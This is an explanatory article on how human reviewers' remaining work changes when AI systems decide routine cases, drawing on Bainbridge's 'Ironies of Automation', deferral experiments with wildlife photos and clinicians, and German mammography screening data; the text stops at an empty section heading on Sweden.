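# When AI takes the easy cases: what happens to the human reviewer's remaining work

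## What changes when a machine takes the easy cases

Organisations that make many similar decisions, such as reading X-rays, reviewing reported posts or answering customers, can let an AI system settle the routine cases alone. People then decide the cases that the AI passes to them and check the ones it settled. Researchers were asking whether this kind of work is harder than the old job before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper on automatic control in industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can "make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult" by taking away the easy parts.

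Bainbridge claimed that automating the easy part of a job makes the difficult part harder than it was when the same person did the whole job. This is a stronger claim than saying that the remaining cases are harder on average, which is true whenever the easy ones are removed. That change in the mix of cases would lower reviewers' scores even if the reviewers were as good as before. If Bainbridge is right, automation also causes reviewers to start failing on cases they used to get right.

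### The two jobs that remain

Bainbridge wrote about process industries, where operators keep a physical process within limits, and took some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. What remains may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to how to support the person doing them. The operator's two main jobs are to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced.

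Both jobs, taking over and monitoring, also exist when an AI decides separate cases instead of steering a process. Taking over corresponds to deferral, in which the AI passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Developers commonly set a routing threshold, a confidence level below which the AI defers. The cases a person still decides are the remaining cases, and those the AI decides alone are the auto-decided cases. Monitoring means watching or checking the AI's decisions for errors.

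Bainbridge argued that taking over from automatic controls gets harder partly because unused skills fade. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of watching the controls, the experienced operator may be a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators, who would not have learned the work by hand as the first supervisors of automated plants had. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator has to take unusual actions and should be more skilled and less busy than average.

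Knowledge of the current situation also takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up a set of predictions and decisions rather than a list of readings. An operator called to the controls by an alarm has none of this, and must either act on very little information or take minutes that the process may not allow.

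People monitor badly when little happens, even though monitoring looks like the easier job. Bainbridge relied here on the work of the psychologist Norman Mackworth, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes. In 1943 Mackworth investigated why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Bainbridge concluded that it is impossible for even a highly motivated person to keep an effective watch for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. That goes further than the clock experiment, where performance declined but did not collapse. Researchers still disagree about what declines. Some researchers covered in the 2025 review hold that observers perceive the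 signals about as well as before but become more reluctant to report them.

Monitoring is difficult even for an attentive operator. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task." If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot retrace its decisions and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should win when the two differ.

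*Ironies of Automation* draws on a handful of studies but has no experiment of its own, and it claims only that the problems it describes can occur. A later review, *the ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the same ironies in published and reported cases despite faster and more reliable technology, though such cases cannot show how common the problem is. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. They argue that extended use of agents wears down the attention and judgement people need to oversee them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats this as a central dilemma.

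A plant runs as one continuous process, though, and whoever takes it over needs to know its history. In case review, the file for an X-ray or a loan application may contain everything the reviewer needs. Bainbridge's point about fading skill therefore applies to case review more readily than her point about context. Context matters most when a person takes over something already under way, such as a moving car or a coding agent's task after forty steps.

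### Five meanings of "harder"

People who call the remaining work harder may mean any of five things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

When people say that reviewers do worse once a machine takes the easy cases, they may mean that reviewers get a smaller share of decisions right, or that they spend more time per case. Both figures are averages, so they depend on the case mix, the proportions of easy and hard cases in a person's workload. Removing easy cases lowers average accuracy and raises average time, even if the reviewer is as accurate and quick as before on each remaining case.

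People can lose skill while still doing the job. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, point out that skill decay, the loss of ability through lack of practice, can happen when someone keeps working but no longer practises the part a machine now does. They expect the largest losses in skills that take mental effort, and they warn that experts may not notice, because their results stay good for as long as the AI is helping. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy and flying.

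Deferral complicates that prediction, because a reviewer who gives up the easy cases still practises on the hard ones, perhaps on more of them each day. The reviewer's skill might even improve. It should fade only if the reviewer was learning something from the easy cases, such as what normal looks like, or if total practice drops.

An organisation may also choose to let its staff's skills decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays to keep its staff in practice alongside an automatic checker. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In a numerical example, people and the best checker together detect 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% for people and the weakest checker. If the checker fails, the organisation that had the best one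 at first detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the organisation that had the weakest. These figures depend on the model's chosen settings and are not measurements of a real workforce. The model does offer a mechanism for what Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

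Lost context means that a person is missing information about the current matter, which can happen even when their skill is intact. Gan and Gan distinguish the expert who has not followed the current situation from the reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. The remedies also differ, since a few minutes reading the record may restore context, but skill comes back only with practice.

Greater strain means the work is harder on the person, whether or not the results suffer. Bainbridge thought a monitoring job without skill was one of the worst jobs, "very boring but very responsible", and knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. Recent evidence on AI is thin. Axios, in *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), reported a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California,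 Riverside. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue, and those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. The survey relied on self-reports and did not compare hard cases with mixed ones.

Strain may in turn lower accuracy. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) note that designers of deferral methods have generally assumed constant human accuracy. Their alternative uses simulated reviewers who warm up, peak and then tire as deferred cases accumulate, in one setting falling from 100% accuracy towards 70%. Each deferred case tires the simulated reviewer equally, however hard it is, so the model cannot show whether an hour of only hard cases is more tiring than an hour of mixed ones, which is the question that matters most when an AI removes the easy cases.

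Automation bias is a separate problem from all five. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it as over-reliance on automated recommendations. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two errors. People miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (omission), or they follow its bad advice (commission). Macnamara and colleagues suggest taking the machine away to tell the bias from lost skill, since the bias disappears without the machine but the loss of skill remains. If an AI defers a case without showing its own guess, the reviewer has no suggestion to accept, so automation bias is mainly a hazard of monitoring.

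### Common targets and rare errors

Deferral and monitoring also have opposite effects on prevalence, the share of cases that contain what the reviewer is looking for, such as a cancer or an AI error.

An AI tends to be least confident about the kinds of case that were scarce in its training data, so it tends to defer them to a human reviewer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, using a training set in which 3.21% of the images showed a collapsed lung. When the AI decided 90% of the test images and deferred the other 10%, the three methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung images. A reviewer would then see collapsed lungs at roughly four to five times the usual rate. That alone can change the errors people make. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that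 annotators missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as prevalence rose.

Monitoring a good AI has the reverse effect. If the AI is 99% accurate, only one auto-decided case in a hundred contains an error, and errors become rarer as the AI improves. People also tend to stop looking for errors when a system is reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a scale for this tendency, cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

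### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much case mix can matter even without these human failings. Suppose a team decides 1,000 cases a day. Of these, 800 are easy, and people get 98% of them right, spending 30 seconds on each. The other 200 are hard, and people get 80% of them right, spending 120 seconds on each. An AI then takes 700 of the easy cases and decides them with 99% accuracy. People keep the other 100 easy cases and all the hard ones, and their skill and speed don't change.

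| | People decide everything | AI decides 700 easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases people decide | 1,000 | 300 |
| Hard cases among them | 20% | 67% |
| People's correct decisions | 944 (94.4%) | 258 (86.0%) |
| AI's correct decisions | none | 693 (99.0%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 944 (94.4%) | 951 (95.1%) |
| Average time per human case | 48 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Total human time | 13 h 20 min | 7 h 30 min |

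Human accuracy falls from 94.4% to 86.0%, although the reviewers still get 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones right. A manager who looked only at the overall figure would wrongly conclude that they had become much worse. They make fewer mistakes than before, 42 a day instead of 56, but over 300 decisions instead of 1,000. The accuracy of the whole system rises from 94.4% to 95.1%, because the AI is one percentage point more accurate than people on the 700 cases it handles.

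The number of cases people decide falls by 70%, but their working time falls by only 44%, because the AI takes the quick ones. A manager who cut the team by 70% to match the caseload would have four hours of staff time for seven and a half hours of work.

The gain in accuracy is small, at seven more correct decisions in a thousand. Seven extra mistakes among the 200 hard cases would cancel it, lowering reviewers' accuracy on those cases from 80% to 76.5%. Their overall score would then fall from 94.4% to 83.7%, instead of to 86.0%, but nearly four-fifths of that fall would still come from the change in case mix. A real decline in reviewers' accuracy could therefore be mistaken for an ordinary effect of harder work.

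The example leaves out a possible benefit. The AI frees 5 hours and 50 minutes a day, enough to give each hard case another 105 seconds. If that extra time raised accuracy on the hard cases by 3.5 points, the system's gain would double. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argues for dividing work this way partly because people can spend the freed effort on the remaining cases. It looks for the split that, with a fixed amount of effort, minimizes the sum of the AI's expected error on the cases it keeps and people's expected error on the rest. On photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect diabetic eye disease, doctors erred on about 5.5% of images and the algorithm on 4%. Splitting the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, partly because more doctors could look at each image that remained. In this calculation, human error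 depends only on the image and the effort spent on it. Bainbridge's worry is that it might also depend on the other cases the doctor reviews.

The example also leaves out the time spent monitoring the AI. Suppose a reviewer rechecks all 700 auto-decided cases at the old pace and overrules the AI whenever they disagree. The checking takes 5 hours and 50 minutes, which is all the time the AI had saved. It also lowers accuracy on those cases from 99% to the reviewer's own 98%, or from 693 correct decisions to 686. This is a small example of Bainbridge's impossible task. Checking improves on the AI's accuracy only if the reviewer overrules it selectively, when they have some reason to know better.

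### The same hard cases

Anyone who claims that the remaining work has become harder therefore has to show that people did worse on the same hard cases, not just that they saw more of them.

Pesenti and colleagues tested how the mix of cases affects reviewers' accuracy. They asked 226 online participants to each classify 150 galaxy images that an AI had deferred as either "smooth" or "non-smooth". The researchers drew the images from two fixed pools, one of each kind, and varied only the proportions. Participants correctly identified 79% of the smooth images when one image in ten was smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when nine in ten were. Because the smooth images came from the same pool each time, the difference in accuracy was due to the proportions rather than to harder images.

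Research on prevalence would suggest more mistakes on the rare kind, but these participants did worse on the common kind. The researchers suspect that people distrust a long run of identical answers and switch when they should not. In the lopsided piles, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run, but this analysis was exploratory. The participants were also not experts, received no feedback and were not warned that the pile might be lopsided. A radiologist who knows which cases the software tends to pass on may be less affected by the imbalance. The experiment also changed the proportions of two kinds of image, which is not quite the same as removing the easy ones.

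The test is harder to run outside the laboratory. A team that cannot show identical cases to two groups can still compare accuracy within bands of difficulty before and after it adopts the AI, as long as someone knows the correct answers. To detect the 3.5-point drop in the worked example with conventional statistical confidence, the team would need about 2,200 hard cases from each period, or eleven days' worth before and eleven after. Without such a comparison, case mix remains another possible explanation, as Gan and Gan note of the colonoscopy evidence.

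One large workplace experiment comes close to the ideal, and one of its findings conflicts with Bainbridge. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer-service workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in August 2024. For 302 of them, chosen at random, an AI agent handled standard chats while the workers supervised and stepped in when necessary. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. Both groups handled non-standard chats without the AI, so they can be compared on similar cases. Workers with the AI gave those chats more attention, switching away from them less often and spending less time away. But standard chats made up less than a tenth of the total, so the AI changed the workers' mix of cases only slightly, and the AI phase lasted 17 days, which left hardly any time for skills to fade.

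The chats that workers took over from the AI went less well, and they show a limit of the test. Some customers were already angry when a worker stepped in. In the chats that the software escalated for this reason, workers sent fewer messages and looked less actively for a solution, and their intervention improved service quality less than it did when the AI had only reached the limit of its abilities. An angry customer whom the AI has failed is a different case from the one a worker would have met at the start, so a fair comparison covers all chats of that type from the first message, whoever finishes them. On that basis, customers' ratings of the standard chats fell substantially, although each of those chats had a worker assigned to supervise it.

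## Two experiments on cases an AI declined to decide

Researchers often use old records to predict how accurate a deferral system will be. They take cases that people decided without the AI, assign some to the AI, keep the people's original decisions for the rest, and count the correct answers. This method assumes that people will judge a deferred case as they would have before the AI arrived. Two experiments tested that assumption, one with wildlife photographs and one with hospital patients.

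### Photographs in the middle band

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used pictures from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label photographs from motion-triggered cameras. Wind and heat trigger the cameras so often that about 70% of the pictures contain no animal. Someone has to remove the empty ones before anyone can identify species. Animals can be hard to spot because they may be camouflaged, far away or partly out of the frame.

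A group of AI models gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. The deferral rule sets a band of scores in which the models are less reliable than a person. A person decides the photographs that score inside the band, and the system uses the models' answer for the rest. The researchers chose the band by trying many pairs of upper and lower limits on past data. They looked for the pair that gave the highest overall accuracy without too many photographs being deferred, and settled on deferring about 1%.

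In those data, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 99.4%, so people and the AI made partly different mistakes, and dividing the work could have improved accuracy.

The researchers then showed 80 deferred photographs to each of 198 online participants, who rated how sure they were that an animal was present. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers did not tell participants that the AI had deferred on all 80.

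With no message, participants were right on 58.4% of the photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Telling them only that the AI had deferred, in a note, raised this to 61.9%. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Those averages imply accuracy of about 56% with the prediction alone and about 59% with both the prediction and the note.

The harm came from photographs the AI had got wrong. When participants saw only its prediction, they were right on 41.9% of these, worse than guessing, compared with an average of 50.6% under the other three messages. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while correct ones raised it by only 5.1. Bondi and colleagues think this is because participants judging alone already agreed with the AI on about 70% of the photographs it had got right, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers. Seeing the prediction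 raised participants' agreement with the AI by 11.6 points when their confidence was low and by 4.5 points when it was high.

The researchers suspect that the note about deferral made people concentrate harder, but they had no timing data to check this. Two specialists who took the same test also did better with the note. In a real escalation queue, the AI has deferred every case, so reviewers would always see the note and might stop noticing it.

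### How much harder the photographs were

The gap between the participants' 58.4% and the volunteers' 96.1% does not show that deferral made the job much harder, because the two figures come from different people. The volunteers belonged to the labelling project, while the participants had seen a short explanation and ten practice photographs. The correct answers also came from the volunteers' consensus, which probably favours the volunteers and may be least reliable on the most ambiguous photographs. Measuring the effect of deferral would require the same participants' accuracy on photographs the AI had decided for itself, which is missing.

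Bondi and colleagues also chose the 80 photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, whereas it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. Using the real proportion would raise the participants' score by only about a point, so the balancing explains little of the gap with the volunteers. It has a larger effect on the comparison between people and the AI. In the experiment, participants who knew only that the AI had deferred scored 61.9%, compared with the AI's 50%. With the real proportion, their lead would shrink from almost twelve points to about five. Since the system defers only 1% of photographs, a five-point gain on those would raise its overall accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points.

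Deferral shows only that the AI is unsure, not that people can do better. A designer who expected these participants to keep their usual 96% accuracy on deferred photographs would have badly overestimated them.

Deferral also saves less time than Bondi and colleagues suggested. They estimated that people would spend at most about 3 hours a month on deferred photographs, compared with 302 hours to review all 109,000. They allowed five to ten seconds for a difficult photograph and one second for an easy one, but the 302 hours is right only if every photograph takes ten seconds. At one second each, 109,000 photographs take about 30 hours. So on their own assumptions, deferral removes only about 90% of the work, even though it removes 99% of the photographs.

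### Why people struggle with the same images

Participants who did not see the AI's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs it classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong. They could not have copied the AI, so something about the photographs it got wrong must have made them hard for people too. The score near 50% suggests that people could not tell whether there was an animal, rather than that they reliably made the AI's mistake.

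Vision researchers measure this kind of overlap with a statistic called error consistency. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers will agree often by chance, so the statistic removes that part:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the two observers' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark that tests vision models on images unlike their training data, reports values from 0.15 to 0.45 for models compared with people.

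Even those modest values can make a large difference to a reviewer. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of images. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of images, and the person would get 10% of the model's failures wrong, the same as for any other image. With an error consistency of 0.15, the person would get about 24% of them wrong, and with 0.45, about 51%. A real set of deferred images would be easier than the model's failures alone, because it also contains images the model would have classified correctly.

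The overlap depends on the model. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group the parts of an image, correlated each model's successes with how often people got the same item right. The correlation was 0.53 for SigLIP, an image model that was more accurate than people, and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. If two models are equally accurate, the one whose errors are less like people's should, all else equal, leave its reviewers more cases that they find easy, which could make their job quite different.

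Adding a second human reviewer may help less than hoped. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that, on distorted images, people's errors were more like other people's than like almost any model's. A colleague is therefore more likely than a model to misjudge the same image.

### Clinicians told that the AI was deferring

The wildlife experiment compared messages on deferred photographs and found that a note about the deferral helped. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a medical experiment in which a similar note came with an increase in one kind of error.

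The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in the United States. About three-quarters were doctors, and most of the others were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They worked from written cases adapted from the records of 45 patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these, or none. Clinicians rated how likely each condition was and then chose treatments, which the researchers marked against the standard treatment for each condition the patient actually had.

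Every clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a separate prediction for each of the three conditions, or 135 predictions across the 45 patients. The researchers picked out 28 predictions with an average accuracy of 10%. One group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction. For the other 134 clinicians, the software replaced those 28 with the words "the model defers to you". Before starting, this group had to confirm they understood that a deferral meant the AI was giving no opinion.

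Clinicians made every decision themselves in all three conditions, so the AI did not remove easy cases from their workload. The experiment tests how people respond to a message that the AI is withholding its prediction. The results below cover only the conditions and patients for which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
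| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who did not | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Average difficulty rating (1 to 4) | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Wrong predictions clearly harmed both diagnosis and treatment. Hiding them undid nearly all of the harm to diagnosis but less than half of the harm to treatment. The 55% for treatment was not significantly below the 62% without AI, but the estimates are imprecise, so a real loss of several points is possible.

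The kind of mistake changed more clearly than the number of mistakes. When the AI deferred, clinicians gave unnecessary treatments about as often as they did without AI, but they missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, a statistically significant rise from 31%. Averaging the two kinds of error partly hides this rise, which matters because failing to treat pneumonia in a hospital may be much worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics.

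This finding warrants caution. Jabbour and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data, and their main outcome was diagnosis. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so the order could have contributed to the result. Tiredness seems an unlikely cause, since it would probably have raised unnecessary treatments too. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, accuracy held steady over 150 deferred images, although that task took only about ten minutes.

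Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations, which their data cannot separate. When the AI said nothing about a condition, clinicians may have assumed the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that silence did not mean this. They may have given more weight to the conditions the AI did mention, because those came to mind more easily. Or the deferral may have made the case seem harder and led them into slower, more analytic reasoning, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

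Treating the AI's lack of an answer as a "no" could be especially risky with a real deferral system. In the X-ray tests by Pesenti and colleagues, the AI tended to defer cases of collapsed lung, so a deferral made it slightly more likely that the patient had one.

The difficulty ratings fit the third explanation only loosely. They rose when the AI deferred, but only by a tenth of a point on a scale where 1 meant "not at all difficult". Clinicians apparently found these cases easy while getting more than a third of the treatment decisions wrong, so a manager could not rely on staff to report which deferred cases were hard.

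### What the medical result leaves open

Hiding the wrong predictions still seems to have been better than showing them, even though clinicians missed more treatments on the decisions the AI left to them. On the predictions that were mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those whose AI sometimes deferred. Weighting the accuracy on each group of predictions by the group's size gives rough overall accuracies of 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the deferring AI.

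The same figures show that, as with the wildlife photographs, the cases the AI mostly got wrong were also harder for people. Without any AI, clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time for conditions where the AI was mostly right and 62% of the time for conditions where it was mostly wrong.

Experience with AI may reduce the effect of the message. Among the 78 clinicians who had used AI in their practice, the rate of missed treatments barely changed, from 35% without AI to 37% when the AI deferred. Among the other 181, it rose from 30% to 43%. The comparison was exploratory and had no significance test, and the experienced group was older and included more doctors. Missed diagnoses also rose in both groups, by five percentage points among the experienced clinicians and eight among the others, so the evidence that experience protects clinicians is weak.

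The deferral in this experiment was also better than any real system could manage, because the researchers knew the correct answers and chose by hand which predictions to hide. They hid a few good predictions too, but a real system would have to rely on signals such as the AI's confidence, so it would hide more good advice and show more bad advice. The gap between 76% and 81% suggests how much hiding good advice would hurt performance. Jabbour and colleagues also point out that clinicians answering an online survey do not face the pressure of treating a patient, and that proper training might have prevented the misunderstanding about deferral.

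### Whether to show the AI's guess

An AI that defers usually still has a best guess, and the designer must decide whether the reviewer sees it. The same choice arises when an AI rating other systems' answers passes an uncertain comparison to a person. In the wildlife experiment, the balanced sample exaggerates the apparent case for hiding the guess. Showing it lowered accuracy by nearly two points, but the AI was right on exactly half of the 80 photographs, no better than chance. If it had been right on 57.7% of them, as it was for deferred photographs in general, the same gains and losses would have lowered accuracy by less than one point.

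No one appears to have repeated either experiment directly, but later studies suggest that the answer varies with the task. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) compared people's decisions with and without AI advice, using data from earlier experiments. People sorting fraudulent emails from legitimate ones were right 79% of the time alone and 76% with the AI's label. People identifying noisy photographs improved from 77% to 85% with a short list of likely answers from the AI. The form of the advice also differed between the two tasks, and a list leaves the person more to decide than a single label does.

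Giacchetta and colleagues then trained a system to show advice only where it was likely to help. For each case, the system estimates how much the advice would reduce people's error rate, and shows it if the reduction is large enough. On the emails, accuracy peaked at 81% when the system could show advice on up to 30% of cases. A simpler rule, which showed advice on the cases where a classifier was least certain, never did better than showing no advice, perhaps because the AI's advice can also be poor on the hard cases where people need help.

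*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to pass uncertain cases to people with its prediction visible. But showing the predictions added a negligible amount to what automation alone achieved. Participants tended to give the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. People had the opposite problem in the wildlife experiment, where wrong predictions misled them.

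Telling people that an AI has deferred a case to them does not always change their performance. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 196 people. They did better and were more satisfied with the task when an AI chose their cases, whether or not they knew it had done so. The researchers attribute this to greater self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability. According to Pesenti and colleagues, the comparison was with cases drawn at random, so people handled the cases the AI passed on better than average. How hard deferred work is for people therefore depends on whether the AI passes on the cases it handles poorly or the cases people handle well.

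Leaving that choice to people may not work well. In an experiment by Gupta and co-authors (2019), people and an AI together outperformed the AI alone only when the AI did the delegating. People delegated badly because they could not judge which cases they were likely to get wrong. Giacchetta and colleagues ran two further studies with 545 people, comparing advice that participants requested with advice that the system chose to show. On the photographs, participants were more accurate when the system chose (80%) than when they did (77%). On the emails, accuracy did not differ significantly, but participants followed the AI's advice 96% of the time when they had requested it and 85% of the time when they had not, so people seem to take advice more readily when they have asked for it.

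## Radiology when AI sorts out the normal scans

Most breast screening cases are easy. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, screening in North America finds about three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, so nearly every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) is normal. An AI that could safely clear most of the normal ones would leave radiologists with far fewer scans, but harder ones. Screening studies from Germany and Sweden give a good idea of how much work would remain. It is less certain how well radiologists would do that work. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments on searching for rare targets.

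### Three uses of AI

Most European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. In Germany the two work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a senior colleague in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but it takes twice as many readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

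Hospitals can use AI to reorder the reading list, to cut the number of second readings, or to remove normal scans so that no radiologist reads them. Only the third use takes easy cases away from radiologists completely.

When AI reorders the list, radiologists still read every scan, but they can spend a larger share of their time on the harder ones if the software also speeds up the easy ones. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported on 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. They later reported on the same X-rays with AI that put urgent cases first and helped draft the reports. The median time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for a normal X-ray, and from 3 minutes to just under 2 for a critical one. Critical X-rays had taken one and a half times as long as normal ones, but took nearly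 ten times as long with AI. The drafting tool probably explains much of the time saved, and seeing the X-rays a second time may have helped.

A screening programme can cut second readings by letting AI replace one of the two radiologists or decide which scans need both. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screenings. Systems that sorted scans by risk, including some that removed the lowest-risk ones, reduced initial readings by 44% to 70% without finding fewer cancers. But 11 of the 13 studies simulated the change using past screenings. Like the deferral studies based on old records, these simulations assume that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did before.

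### Scans tagged "normal" in Germany

In PRAIM, the largest study of AI in working screening clinics, radiologists could see in their worklist which scans the AI had tagged "normal", but they still had to read every one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI tagged 56.7% of the scans "normal".

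The software also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% of scans it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the software raised an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist therefore formed an opinion before seeing the AI's assessment, unlike the participants in the wildlife experiment, who were misled by wrong predictions.

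Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software or their usual viewer. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, and recalled women at about the same rate in both. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all those in the AI group. Radiologists rejected just over half of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and only longer follow-up can show how often they were right.

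Although PRAIM did not test removal, its reading times allow an estimate of what removal would save. The AI tagged 59.4% of the scans in the AI group as normal. Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others, so the mean for all scans was:

0.594 × 39 + 0.406 × 67 ≈ 50 seconds

The tagged scans account for about 23 of those 50 seconds, so removing them would save about 46% of reading time. The mean time per remaining scan would rise from 50 to 67 seconds, even if radiologists read each scan as quickly as before. As in the worked example, working time would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of cases.

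The saving compared with a clinic that has no AI could be larger, because radiologists saw the "normal" tag and may have read faster as a result. At the other extreme, if they would have spent 67 seconds on each of these scans without the tag, as long as on the others, removing them would save 59% of the old reading time and the mean time per scan would not rise. The actual saving probably lies between these extremes, but Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the usual viewers.

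The AI software had a tab that showed only the tagged scans, one after another, for quick reading. Some radiologists read these first, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious scans. This left them with a separate batch of harder cases, and the 67-second mean leaves out many of those readings. The researchers treated this switching as a source of bias to correct, and did not report whether radiologists read hard scans better or worse when they were batched this way.

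### What removal would miss, and what it would leave

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged scans, or 1.2% of the group's total of 1,679. They sent 8,032 of these scans to consensus conferences and recalled 1,905 women. If each scan had two readings of 39 seconds, the reading took about 3,400 hours, or roughly 170 hours for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

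Careful readers might have found more than those 20 cancers. In the group without AI support, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged scans, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. The gap could be due to chance, to how radiologists chose their viewer, or to automation bias, if the tag made them look less closely.

Removing the scans that the AI classed as normal would leave 105,848 scans in the AI group. Detected cancers would rise from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000 scans, but more than 98% of the remaining scans would still show no detected cancer. The share sent to a consensus conference because radiologists disagreed or had doubts would rise from 12% to 23%.

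The calculation that removing the easy scans would barely affect detection is based on radiologists' actual decisions on the harder scans. They made those decisions while also reading the easy scans or knowing that the AI had set them aside, so the calculation cannot show how they would perform after months of reading only the harder scans.

### Fewer second readings in Sweden

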